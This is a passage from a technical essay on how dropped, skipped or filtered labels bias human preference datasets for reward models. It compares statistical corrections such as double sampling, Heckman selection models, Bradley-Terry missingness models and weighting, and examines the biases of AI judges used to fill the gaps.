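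An auditor could run the same checks on skips. If annotators skip more often late in long sessions, and also choose sympathetic responses more often then, the missing votes would probably have favored sympathetic responses more often than the kept votes do.

MultiPref shows that fuller records are feasible. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset as covering 227 crowdworkers and recording their votes, the strength of each preference, written justifications and time spent. If one of four annotators skips a pair, the other three votes help to show how people divide on it, but they don't show how that annotator would have voted, especially if the annotator skipped it for a reason the other three don't share, such as unfamiliarity with the subject.

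### Asking the same person twice

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building checks into preference datasets to find answers with no stable preference behind them. These checks include repeating items in different sessions, presenting equivalent items in different words, and randomizing the order of presentation. Repeated items could also provide evidence about skips, because the same person may vote on one occasion and skip on the other.

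Suppose annotators are asked twice, a week apart, to choose between the same technical and plain answers. Of those who first chose the technical answer, 10 per cent skip the second time, compared with 25 per cent of those who first chose the plain one. Because the first vote records the preferences of annotators who later skip, this difference shows that skipping is related to preference. The comparison leaves out annotators who skip both times, who may be the most unusual group.

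The first vote may also predict the missing one poorly. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the agreement rate for slight preferences came from only 29 comparisons, and random votes could easily have produced it. The difference in agreement between slight and strong preferences could also be chance. Leaving out the slight ones helped reduce 673 usable preferences to 291. A larger repeat study would have been worthwhile before discarding so many.

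### Response times

A slow answer may indicate a weak preference. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold for one of them. The evidence moves towards the threshold faster when the preference is stronger. If response times are ignored, the model's choice probabilities are those of the Bradley-Terry model.

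Response times can distinguish populations that produce the same votes. If 70 per cent of people choose the technical answer, everyone may lean mildly towards it, or 70 per cent may strongly prefer it while 30 per cent strongly prefer the plain one. With a threshold of 1 and a drift of 3 for strong preferences, the model predicts that the divided population will take about a third as long to answer, on average, as the mildly inclined one. The average drift towards the technical answer is 1.2 in the divided population and 0.42 in the mildly inclined one.

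Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times together can recover a population's average preference, even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. Choices alone can't do this. The proof assumes that everyone has the same decision threshold, so a habitually cautious annotator could be mistaken for one with weak preferences.

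The model has a more basic limit for missing labels, because at a given strength of preference, the time a person takes is independent of which option they pick. The time before a skip might therefore suggest that the choice was close, but not which option the annotator was leaning toward. That would still help show whether skips remove the pairs on which people are most evenly divided.

There is little evidence so far that response times work for comparisons of text. Echenique and colleagues tested their method in simulations and on 98 people choosing between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. In the test with people, the method scored about 0.998 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match to the average preference, compared with about 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone.

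Kaufmann and colleagues tested text comparisons, using a method that trains a reward model to give larger score differences to stronger preferences. On MultiPref, response times were not a useful sign of preference strength, even when the team compared times only within each annotator. Using the strength annotators stated improved the score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points, while using agreement among the four annotators improved it by 3.0 points.

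Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that MultiPref's response times are hard to interpret because annotators also had to rate several qualities and write justifications. A builder could avoid this by stopping the timer when the annotator chooses, before asking for anything else. The agreement result is also a reason to save individual votes, which a builder can use to estimate how strong a preference is instead of deleting pairs with low agreement.

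### Varying the filter at random

A builder can also learn about the pairs a filter drops by randomly varying its threshold. Suppose the builder randomly applies either a strict or a lenient agreement filter to each batch of 100 similar pairs, and the lenient filter keeps every pair the strict one would. The strict filter keeps 60 pairs per batch, 40 of them with labels favouring the technical answer. The lenient filter keeps 80, with 44 such labels. The extra 20 pairs add only 4 labels for the technical answer, or 20 per cent, compared with 67 per cent among the pairs that pass the strict filter.

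Each batch got its filter at random, so a difference this consistent across many batches must come from the filter. Users of the release could do the same calculation without seeing any deleted pairs if the builder marks each batch with its filter and original size. The 20 pairs per batch that even the lenient filter removes remain unknown.

The threshold here acts as an instrumental variable, which affects whether a value is recorded but is otherwise unrelated to the value. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) lists such variables among the ways to handle losses that aren't MAR. A builder could create one for skips by randomly varying how easy it is to skip, for example by asking some annotators for a written reason first. But annotators who want to avoid writing may pick a response without thinking. The request for a reason would then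 affect the votes as well as the skips, and the method would fail.

### Sending dropped pairs back to people

The most direct evidence comes from sending a random sample of dropped pairs back to people for careful labelling. Levis and colleagues call this kind of follow-up double sampling. They were motivated by a study of weight-loss surgery in which many patients had left the health plan before researchers could record their later weight. Staff could telephone some of those patients and ask for it.

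Levis and colleagues prove that a follow-up can reveal the full distribution, including the missing part, under two conditions. Among cases with the same recorded data, the chance that the follow-up obtains a value must not depend on that value, and every kind of missing case must have some chance of being included. A builder can meet both conditions by selecting dropped pairs at random and getting a label for every selected pair.

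The sample can be surprisingly small. For a share p estimated from n independent labels, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It is widest at p = 0.5. Setting it to 5 percentage points gives

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385

The number of pairs to relabel hardly depends on how many are missing. HelpSteer2-Preference lost about 3,020 pairs, and a builder would need to relabel about 340 of them for the same precision. Lambert estimates that a human label costs from one dollar to more than ten, so 385 labels would cost from about $400 to $4,000 or more.

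In a version of the opening example with 10,000 pairs, 4,000 votes favour the technical answer, 2,000 favour the plain one and 4,000 are missing. If 30 per cent of the 385 follow-up labels favour the technical answer, the estimate for all 10,000 pairs is 0.6 × 67 + 0.4 × 30, or about 52 per cent. The missing labels make up 40 per cent of the total, so a 5-point margin of error on them becomes a 2-point margin on the total. The gap between 67 per cent in the kept labels and 30 per cent in the follow-up labels also shows clearly that these losses depended on preference.

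With 385 follow-up labels, a true gap of seven points would produce a statistically significant result about 80 per cent of the time, and a smaller gap would do so less often. Noonan, Adediran and colleagues (2022), in *An integrated approach to test for missing not at random*, simulated datasets of 1,000 records with about 30 per cent of a continuous outcome missing. When they recovered every missing value, their test detected in 83 per cent of cases that missingness depended on the outcome. When they recovered a random 30 per cent of the missing values, the detection rate fell to 49 per cent. A small follow-up that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that the losses were MAR.

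Choosing the most informative cases raised the 49 per cent to 60. Noonan and colleagues selected them using a recorded variable, which for preference data might be the topic or the difference in length. But a builder who follows up only on coding questions learns nothing about the missing poetry comparisons, which violates the second condition in Levis and colleagues' proof. Targeting suits a builder who only wants to know whether there is a problem. To estimate the overall preference, the builder should follow up on some dropped pairs of every kind, and can sample some kinds more heavily if the analysis uses weights to correct for it.

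The 385 figure also assumes that the labels are independent. When labels come in groups of n with a correlation of ρ within each group, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction that multiplies the required sample by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. If each follow-up annotator labels 20 pairs and ρ is 0.05, the factor is 1.95 and the builder needs about 750 labels. Shared working conditions could have a larger effect. In one of their illustrations, groups of 200 annotators with a correlation of 0.1 reduce 1,000 labels to the equivalent of 48 independent ones, though nobody has measured this correlation for preference annotation.

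One label per pair gives the average preference among dropped pairs, but doesn't show how much people disagree about each pair. If half the labels favour the technical answer, people could be evenly split on every pair, or everyone could prefer the technical answer on half the pairs and the plain one on the rest. Two independent labels per pair would distinguish these cases, because the two annotators would disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second.

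### When the follow-up has gaps of its own

Noonan and colleagues assume that everyone in the follow-up responds, and acknowledge that this may be unrealistic. Levis and colleagues explain that whether it is realistic depends on the follow-up method. Patients may refuse a telephone interview for reasons related to the missing outcome, but a researcher can read old medical charts without their cooperation. Reading votes that a filter removed is like reading a chart. Asking people to judge a pair that others skipped is more like a telephone interview, because whatever made the pair hard to judge is still there.

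If a fifth of the follow-up labels are missing too, the labels collected from the random sample may no longer represent the dropped pairs. Forcing annotators to answer would produce guesses. It is better to record the second skip and the reason for it, offer the pair to someone with the relevant knowledge, and report how many pairs still have no label. An analyst can then make worst-case assumptions about only those pairs, an approach that *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2017) develops for randomised experiments.

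Careful labelling may also measure something other than the original vote. Ghafouri and colleagues review evidence that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. An annotator who spends fifteen minutes checking sources may choose differently from one who spends two minutes reading. Annotators may also interpret "helpful" as informative, supportive or practical, and someone who consistently uses one interpretation will pass any repeatability test. If the follow-up instructions define the word more narrowly than the original ones, that alone may make the preferences differ.

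A builder can check for this by mixing some kept pairs into the follow-up without telling the annotators which are which. Suppose the technical answer got 67 per cent of the original votes on the kept pairs, but gets only 55 per cent of the careful labels on the same pairs and 45 per cent of those on the dropped pairs. The gap between 67 and 45 is 22 points, but 12 of those come from the change in procedure. The other 10 are the difference between kept and dropped pairs when annotators judge both with the same care. With 385 pairs of each kind, the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be chance.

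## Can a model of the dropping process correct the bias?

Relabelling dropped pairs costs money, and someone who has only the filtered dataset may not have the pairs to relabel. The statistical alternative is a selection model, which jointly models the preference and the chance that its label is kept. If the model correctly describes how labels were dropped, an analyst can use it to estimate preferences across the full set from the kept labels.

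### Two equations with related errors

The economist James Heckman developed the best-known selection model in the 1970s. It suits problems such as estimating what determines wages, where researchers see wages only for people who work, and those people are not a random sample.

For preference data, let S be how strongly an annotator favours response 1, with negative values for response 2. The model has a preference equation and a retention equation:

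S = D + u

A = m + v

D is the difference between the two responses' scores, and u is the annotator's departure from it. In the second equation, m summarises the recorded features that affect retention, and v covers everything else. The label is kept (R = 1) if A is above zero. The errors u and v may be correlated, with correlation ρ. If annotators who like response 1 more than the scores predict are also less likely to skip, ρ is positive and the kept labels overstate D.

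The size of the overstatement follows from assuming that the errors are jointly normal, with standard deviation σ for u and 1 for v. In that case u equals ρσv plus a remainder unrelated to v, so the average u among kept labels is ρσ times the average v among them. A label survives only if v exceeds −m. The average of a standard normal variable above that point is φ(m)/Φ(m), where φ(m) is the height of the bell curve at m and Φ(m) is the share of labels that survive. Therefore

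average S among kept labels = D + ρσ × φ(m)/Φ(m)

Statisticians call the last fraction the inverse Mills ratio. It is 0.195 if 90 per cent of labels are kept and 0.644 if 60 per cent are. If ρσ is 0.5, the average preference in the kept labels is too high by about 0.10 in the first case and 0.32 in the second.

In Heckman's two-step method, the analyst first fits the retention equation to all the comparisons, kept and dropped, and calculates the ratio for each kept one. The analyst then adds the ratio to the preference equation as an explanatory variable, whose coefficient estimates ρσ. With two-way labels instead of graded ones, analysts usually apply the same logic by fitting both equations together by maximum likelihood. Either way, the dropped comparisons must still be in the dataset with their labels blank, because the retention equation can't be fitted if a builder has deleted whole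 pairs.

The model suits skips better than agreement filters. It assumes that retention rises or falls steadily with the preference for response 1, but an agreement filter keeps strong preferences on both sides and drops the pairs in between. When response 1 is better, the filter tends to keep labels from annotators who like it more than expected. When response 2 is better, it tends to keep labels from those who like response 1 less than expected. If the order of the responses is random, these opposite correlations cancel, so an analyst could estimate ρ as zero and conclude that a filter that triples the log-odds caused no bias.

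### Why the correction needs outside help

Suppose the length difference between two responses affects both which one people prefer and whether they skip. The correction term, the inverse Mills ratio, then depends on length too, and the analyst has to separate it from the direct effect of length on preference. The two differ only in shape, since the direct effect is a straight line and the inverse Mills ratio is a curve.

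The curve is nearly straight. As retention rises from 30 to 50 to 70 per cent, the ratio falls from 1.16 to 0.80 to 0.50. A straight line between the two ends would pass through 0.83 in the middle. The whole correction would depend on the difference between 0.80 and 0.83, and on the assumption that the errors are exactly normal. A slight curve in the real effect of length would be enough to make the correction wrong.

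A credible correction therefore needs an instrumental variable that affects retention but not preference, like the randomly varied filter described earlier. Suppose a builder randomly assigns each comparison to a lenient reviewer, who keeps 90 per cent of labels, or a strict one, who keeps 60 per cent. The average preference for a technical answer is 0.40 among the labels the lenient reviewer kept and 0.62 among those the strict reviewer kept. If no labels were dropped, the two averages would differ only by chance, so the difference of 0.22 comes from the reviewing. The inverse Mills ratios differ by 0.45, so ρσ is 0.22/0.45, or about 0.49. The lenient reviewer's average is too high by 0.49 × 0.195, or about 0.10, and the corrected preference is 0.30.

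This still relies on the normal curve to extrapolate from 90 to 100 per cent retention, but the extrapolation is short. If the lenient reviewer kept 99 per cent, the ratio would be only 0.03 and the shape of the curve would hardly matter.

Labelling work offers several candidates for this role.

| What the builder assigns at random | Effect on retention | What the correction assumes |
|---|---|---|
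| Number of annotators for a pair | A unanimity filter drops more pairs as the number rises | Annotators vote the same way however many colleagues judge the pair |
| Reviewer who checks the label | Strict reviewers reject more labels | Strict reviewers reject everything a lenient one would, and annotators don't know who will check their work |
| Bonus for answering every comparison | Annotators skip less | People who would have skipped give a real preference instead of a guess |
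| Position of a pair in the session | Tired annotators skip more | Tiredness affects whether people answer but not what they answer |

The last is the weakest, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that working conditions change preferences. The number of annotators looks the safest, because people who work independently have no reason to know it. But the analyst should compare individual votes rather than combined labels, because the number of votes directly affects an average or a majority.

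Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer the technical answer in every pair, and the builder keeps only the pairs on which all annotators agree. Among the kept pairs, the annotators prefer the technical answer 84 per cent of the time if there are two of them and 93 per cent if there are three. If D is the log-odds of the original preference, the log-odds among the kept pairs are 2D = 1.69 and 3D = 2.54. Subtracting the first from the second gives D = 0.85, which corresponds to the original 70 per cent.

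The subtraction is less accurate if the pairs differ in ways the analyst can't see. If half of them split people evenly and the other half split them 90 to 10, the average is still 70 per cent, but the surviving votes show 80 and 87 per cent, and the same subtraction gives 62. So random assignment doesn't remove the need for a correct formula. The builder can avoid the formula by giving some randomly chosen pairs only one annotator. A unanimity rule can't remove a lone annotator's vote, so these votes show the 70 per cent directly.

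### A Bradley-Terry model for missing answers

The closest precedent for preference data comes from survey research. In *Missing observations in paired comparison data*, Dittrich, Francis and colleagues (2012) studied surveys in which each person is asked to compare every pair from a short list of items but leaves some comparisons blank. They suggest that such blanks are usually either MCAR or MNAR. Their method combines a Bradley-Terry model of the answers with a model of which answers are missing.

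Hatzinger and Dittrich (2011), in *prefmod*, slides on the authors' software package of that name, give a logistic version of the second model. Let y be 1 if the person prefers the first item and −1 if they prefer the second. In the coding used here, where R = 0 marks a missing label,

P(R = 0 | y) = exp(α + βy)/(1 + exp(α + βy))

The parameter α sets how often answers go missing overall, and β sets how much the chance of a missing answer depends on the answer itself. If β is zero, both answers are equally likely to be missing. If β is positive, the odds of a missing answer are exp(2β) times as high for people who prefer the first item as for people who prefer the second.

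Take three items, A, B and C. Suppose that people prefer A to B with odds of 2 to 1, and B to C with the same odds, and always answer those two questions. The Bradley-Terry model then implies odds of 4 to 1 for A over C, or 80 per cent. With α = −0.67 and β = 0.42, 44 per cent of people who prefer A to C leave that question blank, against 25 per cent of those who prefer C. For someone who prefers A to B and B to C but leaves the third question blank, the likelihood adds up the two answers they might have given:

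2/3 × 2/3 × (0.80 × 0.44 + 0.20 × 0.25) = 0.18

The analyst does this for every pattern of answers and blanks, multiplies the results over all respondents, and finds the values of α, β and the scores that make the product largest.

A model with random losses can always fit the kept data as well as a model with selective losses, so nobody can estimate β from a single comparison. In the earlier example with 40 of 100 labels missing, β = 0 and β = −0.90 fit the counts equally well. Several linked comparisons make an estimate possible only because the Bradley-Terry model restricts how their answers can relate to one another.

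In the A, B and C example, 100 people would leave about 45 votes for A over C, 15 for C over A, and 40 blanks. The kept votes have odds of 3 to 1. The other two comparisons imply odds of 4 to 1, so under the model, 35 of the 40 missing votes were for A. But the blanks could also be random and the true odds 3 to 1, if the Bradley-Terry model is slightly wrong. A population with varied tastes could easily produce such odds. The estimate of β can't distinguish votes lost in a biased way from a preference model that fits poorly.

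### What the two surveys found

Dittrich and colleagues applied their model to a survey about five qualities of a good teacher and found little evidence that the missing answers were MNAR. In their course materials, *Paired Comparison Preference Models*, Dittrich and Hatzinger (2011) use what appears to be a four-quality version of the same survey as a worked example. In it, 239 education students in Vienna compared well-structured instruction, class management, getting pupils to participate, and support for individual pupils. Dittrich and Hatzinger exclude every student with a missing answer before fitting any model, and their estimates imply that about 71 per cent of students would put structure ahead of class management.

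The course also sets the test for MNAR as an exercise. Students fit a model without any α or β for the items, add an α for each item, then add a β for each, and check whether the βs improve the fit by more than chance would. A result of "little evidence" could mean that β is near zero, that there were too few blanks to estimate β well, or that a bias in the losses happened to offset a flaw in the Bradley-Terry model. According to the exercise sheet, the software also can't combine the MNAR model with respondents' characteristics. This is a serious gap because recording a characteristic such as expertise can turn an MNAR loss into an MAR one.

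The other dataset comes from 98 students at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, who compared four hostile statements about immigrants, such as that foreigners increase crime rates or threaten the local culture. People might well hide their views on this subject. Hatzinger and Dittrich fitted the data under MCAR and under MNAR, and the order of the statements was the same in both, with crime at the top and culture at the bottom.

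The agreement is mildly reassuring about the ranking but doesn't show which assumption is right, and the slides report no test between them. The MNAR model has to estimate four αs and four βs as well as the scores from at most 588 student answers. The package's current manual, *prefmod* (Hatzinger and Maier, 2025), labels the dataset as having "forced NAs" (forced missing values) without explaining the term. If the researchers imposed the missing values, the data can demonstrate the software but can't show why students avoid a question.

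The package has a simpler check, which estimates the scores separately for people who answered everything and people who left something blank. The manual calls this a check for "ignorable missing", although it can't determine whether the missingness is ignorable. A difference between the groups would rule out MCAR, but the missing answers could still be MAR, because each person's other answers are on record. Finding no difference wouldn't rule out MNAR, since the blank answers could be unusual even if the same people's other answers are not.

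### Applying it to responses from language models

Size is one of three obstacles to using this method on a preference dataset. The package tracks every possible pattern of answers, and six items produce 15 comparisons and 32,768 patterns, or about 14 million patterns if ties are allowed. Hatzinger and Maier recommend at most six items, or five with ties. An analyst could avoid this limit by treating comparisons as independent and including α and β in an ordinary reward model, so that each dropped label adds only two terms to the likelihood.

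The meaning of β also depends on the order in which the analyst lists the items. The software calculates β for a comparison by adding a number for each of the two items, but the sign of y depends on which item is listed first. With four or more items, changing the order can therefore change the fit. The order is usually arbitrary in preference pairs, so it would make more sense to tie β to a feature, such as which response is longer or which one a reward model prefers.

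A harder problem is that most preference pairs appear only once, each with its own prompt and responses. Survey respondents compare the same few items repeatedly, so their data contain chains like A, B and C. Preference pairs are linked only by the similarities that the reward model finds in the text, and the estimate of β would depend on those similarities being exactly right. When a builder chose the dropping rule, writing it into the model is safer than estimating it. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues do this for rankings by explicitly modeling which ranks remain.

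### Weighting the labels that remain

Inverse-probability weighting models the dropping process, not the preferences. It weights each kept label by 1 divided by its probability of being kept, so that the label also represents similar labels that were dropped.

Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 70 of 100 comparisons about science and 40 of 100 about poetry, or 55 per cent overall. A dataset builder who has too much poetry keeps a random 80 per cent of the science labels and 20 per cent of the poetry labels. The longer answer is now preferred in 56 of 80 science labels and 8 of 20 poetry labels, or 64 per cent overall. Weighting each label by the inverse of the fraction kept for its topic, which is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for science and 1/0.2 = 5 for poetry, gives the longer answer 70 + 40 = 110 out of 200 and restores the original 55 per cent.

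These labels are missing at random (MAR), and a reward model that could represent both topics perfectly wouldn't need the weights. The weights help with estimating overall averages and with training models that can't represent both topics perfectly. In Gopalan and colleagues' example of three responses, deleting 800 of 1,000 labels from two of the pairs reversed the ranking. Giving the surviving labels in those pairs a weight of 5 would restore the original balance.

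Suppose instead that the poetry losses depend on the vote. The dataset still has 20 poetry labels, but only 4 of the 40 votes for the longer answer survive, along with 16 of the 60 votes for the shorter one. Poetry's retention rate is still 20 per cent, so the analyst again uses a weight of 5. The weighted total for the longer answer is 70 + 20 = 90, or 45 per cent. The unweighted estimate is 60 per cent, which is closer to the true 55. Weighting has made the estimate worse by giving more influence to the topic with the biased losses.

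The correct weights for poetry would be 10 for votes for the longer answer and 3.75 for votes for the shorter one, but the analyst can't calculate them without knowing how the missing people voted. Weights built from recorded features are the same for every vote on the same kind of pair. They can change how much poetry counts relative to science, but not the split within poetry, so the shift of log(k1/k2) in the log-odds remains.

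Weights can correct an MNAR loss if the builder deliberately sets the probability of keeping each label, as analysts do in local case-control sampling. Suppose that 70 of 100 annotators agree with a filtering model and 30 don't. If the filter kept a random tenth of the 30 contrary votes instead of deleting them all, 3 would remain, and giving each a weight of 10 would restore the 70 to 30 split on average. The builder could then recover the original preferences from a mostly filtered dataset, but with more noise, because each of the 3 votes would count ten times, including any misclicks.

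Sometimes an analyst can avoid bias from dropped labels without modelling the dropping process. Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal list several ways, including conditioning on more variables, adding parameters and even discarding more data. In the poetry example, leaving out all the poetry would give an accurate answer about science. That seems a poor choice if developers want a model that can discuss poems, but it makes clear what the data can support.

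### Learning from copies and silence

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* applies a model of the dropping process to chatbot users who may like a response without copying it. Its method, ImplicitRM, works on single responses and treats a copy as the product of two hidden events:

copied = liked × acted

A user copies a response only if they like it and tend to copy responses they like in that kind of conversation. People often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy part of a casual chat. Copying never records a dislike, so the missing labels are as lopsided as those dropped by a model-agreement filter.

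Responses fall into four groups, depending on whether the user liked the response and whether they were disposed to act. Every copied response belongs in the liked-and-acted group. A response that nobody copied could belong to any of the other three, and ImplicitRM estimates the probability of each. Suppose it currently estimates a 0.6 chance that the user likes a response and a 0.5 chance that they are disposed to act. The chance of no copy is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The chance that the user likes the response but isn't disposed to act is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3, which is 43 per cent of 0.7. If nobody copies the response, the method therefore trains the reward model on it as 43 per cent liked and 57 per cent disliked, updates both estimates, and repeats.

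The paper proves that the training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct. This is a strong condition, since anyone with the correct probabilities would already know how likely users were to be satisfied. The data directly show only the product of the share of users who like a response and the share of those who then copy it. A copying rate of 30 per cent could come from 60 per cent of users liking the response and half of those copying it, or from 30 per cent liking it and all of them copying it. As in Heckman's model without an outside variable, the method has to separate the two shares by assuming how each depends on the text. A more direct approach would be to ask a random sample of users whether they liked the response.

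To simulate missing feedback, the team converted the explicit ratings in three datasets (the original HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers harmful answers) to likes and dislikes, then hid some of the likes with a probability that depended on the true rating. They left the test labels intact. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the test labels that each method's predictions explain.

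| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied response as disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust weighting | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Best competing method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Basic weighting helped little, and on HelpSteer it was worse than no correction. The study attributes the weakness of such methods to their need for explicit labels, which forced the team to treat a lack of feedback as dislike. ImplicitRM had the highest R² throughout, although some other methods had smaller average errors on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. As one would expect, its advantage over the naive method on UltraFeedback shrank from about 0.65 to 0.10 as the share of satisfied users who acted rose from 10 to 90 per cent.

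The team also used the reward models to train two language models to avoid harmful answers. On HarmBench, a standard safety test, the larger model scored 0.926 with ImplicitRM, 0.906 with the best competing method and 0.838 with the naive method.

One result suggests that the comparison with the naive method overstates how much ImplicitRM gains from modeling silence. The team tested a version that rules out the liked-but-didn't-act group. By the paper's own formulas, that version treats every uncopied response as disliked, so its training objective for preferences is the same as the naive one. Yet both reduced versions in the paper scored well above the naive method on HelpSteer, at 0.244 and 0.219 against 0.118. Some of the improvement must come from other details of training. The gains of about 0.03 to 0.05 over the best competing methods are probably a better guide to what the model of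 silence adds.

The simulation also treated every copy as a sign of satisfaction, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. Real users sometimes copy bad answers to complain about them, or click by accident. The study is good evidence that modelling silence works better than treating it as dislike when labels go missing in the way the model assumes, but it had no real user logs to test that assumption.

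### Doubly robust and causal methods

A doubly robust method combines a model of the outcome with a model of the chance of observing it, and gives the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. If both models use only recorded features, this guarantee holds when labels are missing at random (MAR) but not when they are missing not at random (MNAR).

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply the idea to a different gap in the data. They estimate how often people would prefer a new language model's answers to a reference model's, when people have only compared answers from the reference model. One approach is to predict the missing verdicts with a preference model. Another is to reweight the recorded verdicts by how much more likely the new model is than the reference model to produce each answer. Their estimator starts with the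 predictions and corrects them with the reweighted prediction errors. It works if either the preference model or the estimate of the reference model's probabilities is right, and it doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption.

The second model here gives the chance that a response was written, but correcting for dropped labels would require the chance that its label survived. Every pair in Xu and colleagues' setup has a label. If the labels have been filtered, the method can even make a correct estimate worse. Suppose that 70 per cent of people prefer the technical account of the blue sky, the preference model correctly predicts this, and filtering has raised the figure in the data to 81 per cent. The estimator would treat the 11-point gap as the preference model's error and correct towards 81.

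*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) models the prompt and responses like a medical treatment and the label as its outcome. Learning what people would prefer then requires, among other things, that no unrecorded factor affects both which texts people see and how they judge them. In the paper's example, chatbot users write their own prompts, and medical experts ask about obscure topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained on those choices could wrongly predict that everyone wants jargon in answers to such questions.

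A further requirement, positivity, is that every relevant combination of features has some chance of appearing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens without it on a dataset where some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. When all the helpfulness labels in training came from ordinary requests and all the harmlessness labels from attempts to elicit harm, three kinds of reward model each scored just under 55 per cent on the reverse combinations, barely better than guessing. Including some reverse combinations in training improved all three. A design that discouraged the model from inferring the user's aim from the type of prompt helped further, except when the training data had no reverse combinations.

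This framework doesn't cover dropped labels either, since every comparison in it has an outcome, but filters can create the same gaps. If people disagree most when one answer is complete and the other is short, an agreement filter will leave fewer of the comparisons that separate those two qualities. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts to people at random so that experts don't see only expert questions, but a builder could still delete the experts' votes later because other annotators disagreed with them.

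## What biases do model-generated replacements bring in?

Selection models and weighting adjust the analysis for gaps in the data without filling them. Developers more often fill the gaps with a model's labels or responses, which statisticians would call imputation. The dataset then looks complete, but it can reflect people's preferences less accurately than if the gaps had been left.

### The size of the error

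Suppose that a builder drops a fraction d of the labels, and that a share p of the lost votes favoured the longer response. An AI judge then labels those pairs and favours the longer response in a share m of them. The kept labels are the same either way, so

error in the overall share = d × (m − p)

Suppose a dataset builder drops 30 per cent of the labels and uses a model judge to replace them. If people would have split evenly between the longer and shorter responses on those pairs, but the judge picks the longer one 70 per cent of the time, the overall share of labels favouring the longer response will be too high by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

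Deleting the pairs also causes an error, because the kept labels stand in for the lost ones. If 30 per cent of the labels are lost, and the longer response is favoured in 60 per cent of the kept labels but 50 per cent of the lost ones, the error is 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.5), or 3 percentage points. Replacement causes twice as large an error here. A judge improves on deletion only if the rate at which it favours the longer response is closer to the rate in the lost labels than the rate in the kept labels is.

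The formula depends on the direction of the judge's mistakes as well as their number. A judge that contradicts people on 20 per cent of the dropped pairs leaves the overall share exactly right if it errs equally often in each direction, but one that contradicts them on 10 per cent, always in favour of the longer answer, makes the share wrong by 3 percentage points. For a reward model, the mistakes also need to balance within each kind of comparison. If a judge wrongly favours long answers about science and short ones about poetry, the errors cancel in the average, but the reward model still learns two false preferences.

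Builders can usually check a judge only on pairs that still have human labels, and its accuracy on those pairs doesn't estimate its error on the dropped ones. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same human comparisons and sorted held-out pairs by the models' average score gap in favour of the recorded label. GPT-4 agreed with that label on 95.6 per cent of the 500 pairs with the largest gaps, but on only 54.4 per cent of pairs with a gap near zero. A builder who tested GPT-4 on the clear pairs that an agreement filter keeps might rate it as 95 per cent accurate, then use it on the close pairs, where it matches human labels only slightly more often than chance. GPT-4 may not be at fault, since two people might agree no more often on such close pairs.

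Testing a judge on contested items can mislead in the other direction, by making the judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examines three datasets in which people rated code summaries, commit messages or the readability of code. On disputed items, an AI judge can seem to agree with the combined human rating better than people agree with one another. Part of this advantage is an artefact, because a median of several ratings is less noisy than one person's rating. Choosing items because the raters disagreed also lowers the raters' agreement without affecting the judge's.

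He and colleagues made the comparison fairer by scoring each person against the others, as they scored the judge. The best judges from the original studies then scored below the human baseline overall. On contested code summaries, a human rater put in the judge's place showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo. Three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) brought no consistent improvement. The data are ratings of single items, but the same artefact would arise if a builder tested a judge on preference pairs removed by an agreement filter.

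### One label for a divided pair

A judge that predicted exactly how people divide would still distort the data if it had to pick one response in each pair. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer the technical response in each of 100 dropped pairs. A judge that always picks the more popular response would label all 100 in favour of the technical one, overstating its share on those pairs by 30 percentage points. If the judge instead outputs a probability of 0.7 and the builder draws each label at random with that probability, about 70 labels favour the technical response and the error in the share is zero on average.

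Most judges don't report reliable probabilities. The ones tested in *Diverging Preferences* usually picked a winner even when annotators disagreed. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) argues that a judge should distinguish a 50–50 split from an 80–20 one. Where several annotators labelled the same item, it trains judges on the proportion who chose each response. Agreement filters remove many of the pairs that annotators disagreed on, which this training needs.

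Builders can also skip the random draw and train the reward model on the probability itself, with a target of 0.7 instead of 1. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used a simpler version called label smoothing, which sets the target for the recorded winner slightly below 1. With a target of 0.9, the best-fitting log-odds are 2.2 instead of infinite. This limits overconfidence but gives a 55–45 pair the same target as a 95–5 pair.

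### What AI judges favour

The gap between m and p also depends on which features of a response the judge favours. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured some of these preferences with pairs of responses that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of these features, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. The tested models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases.

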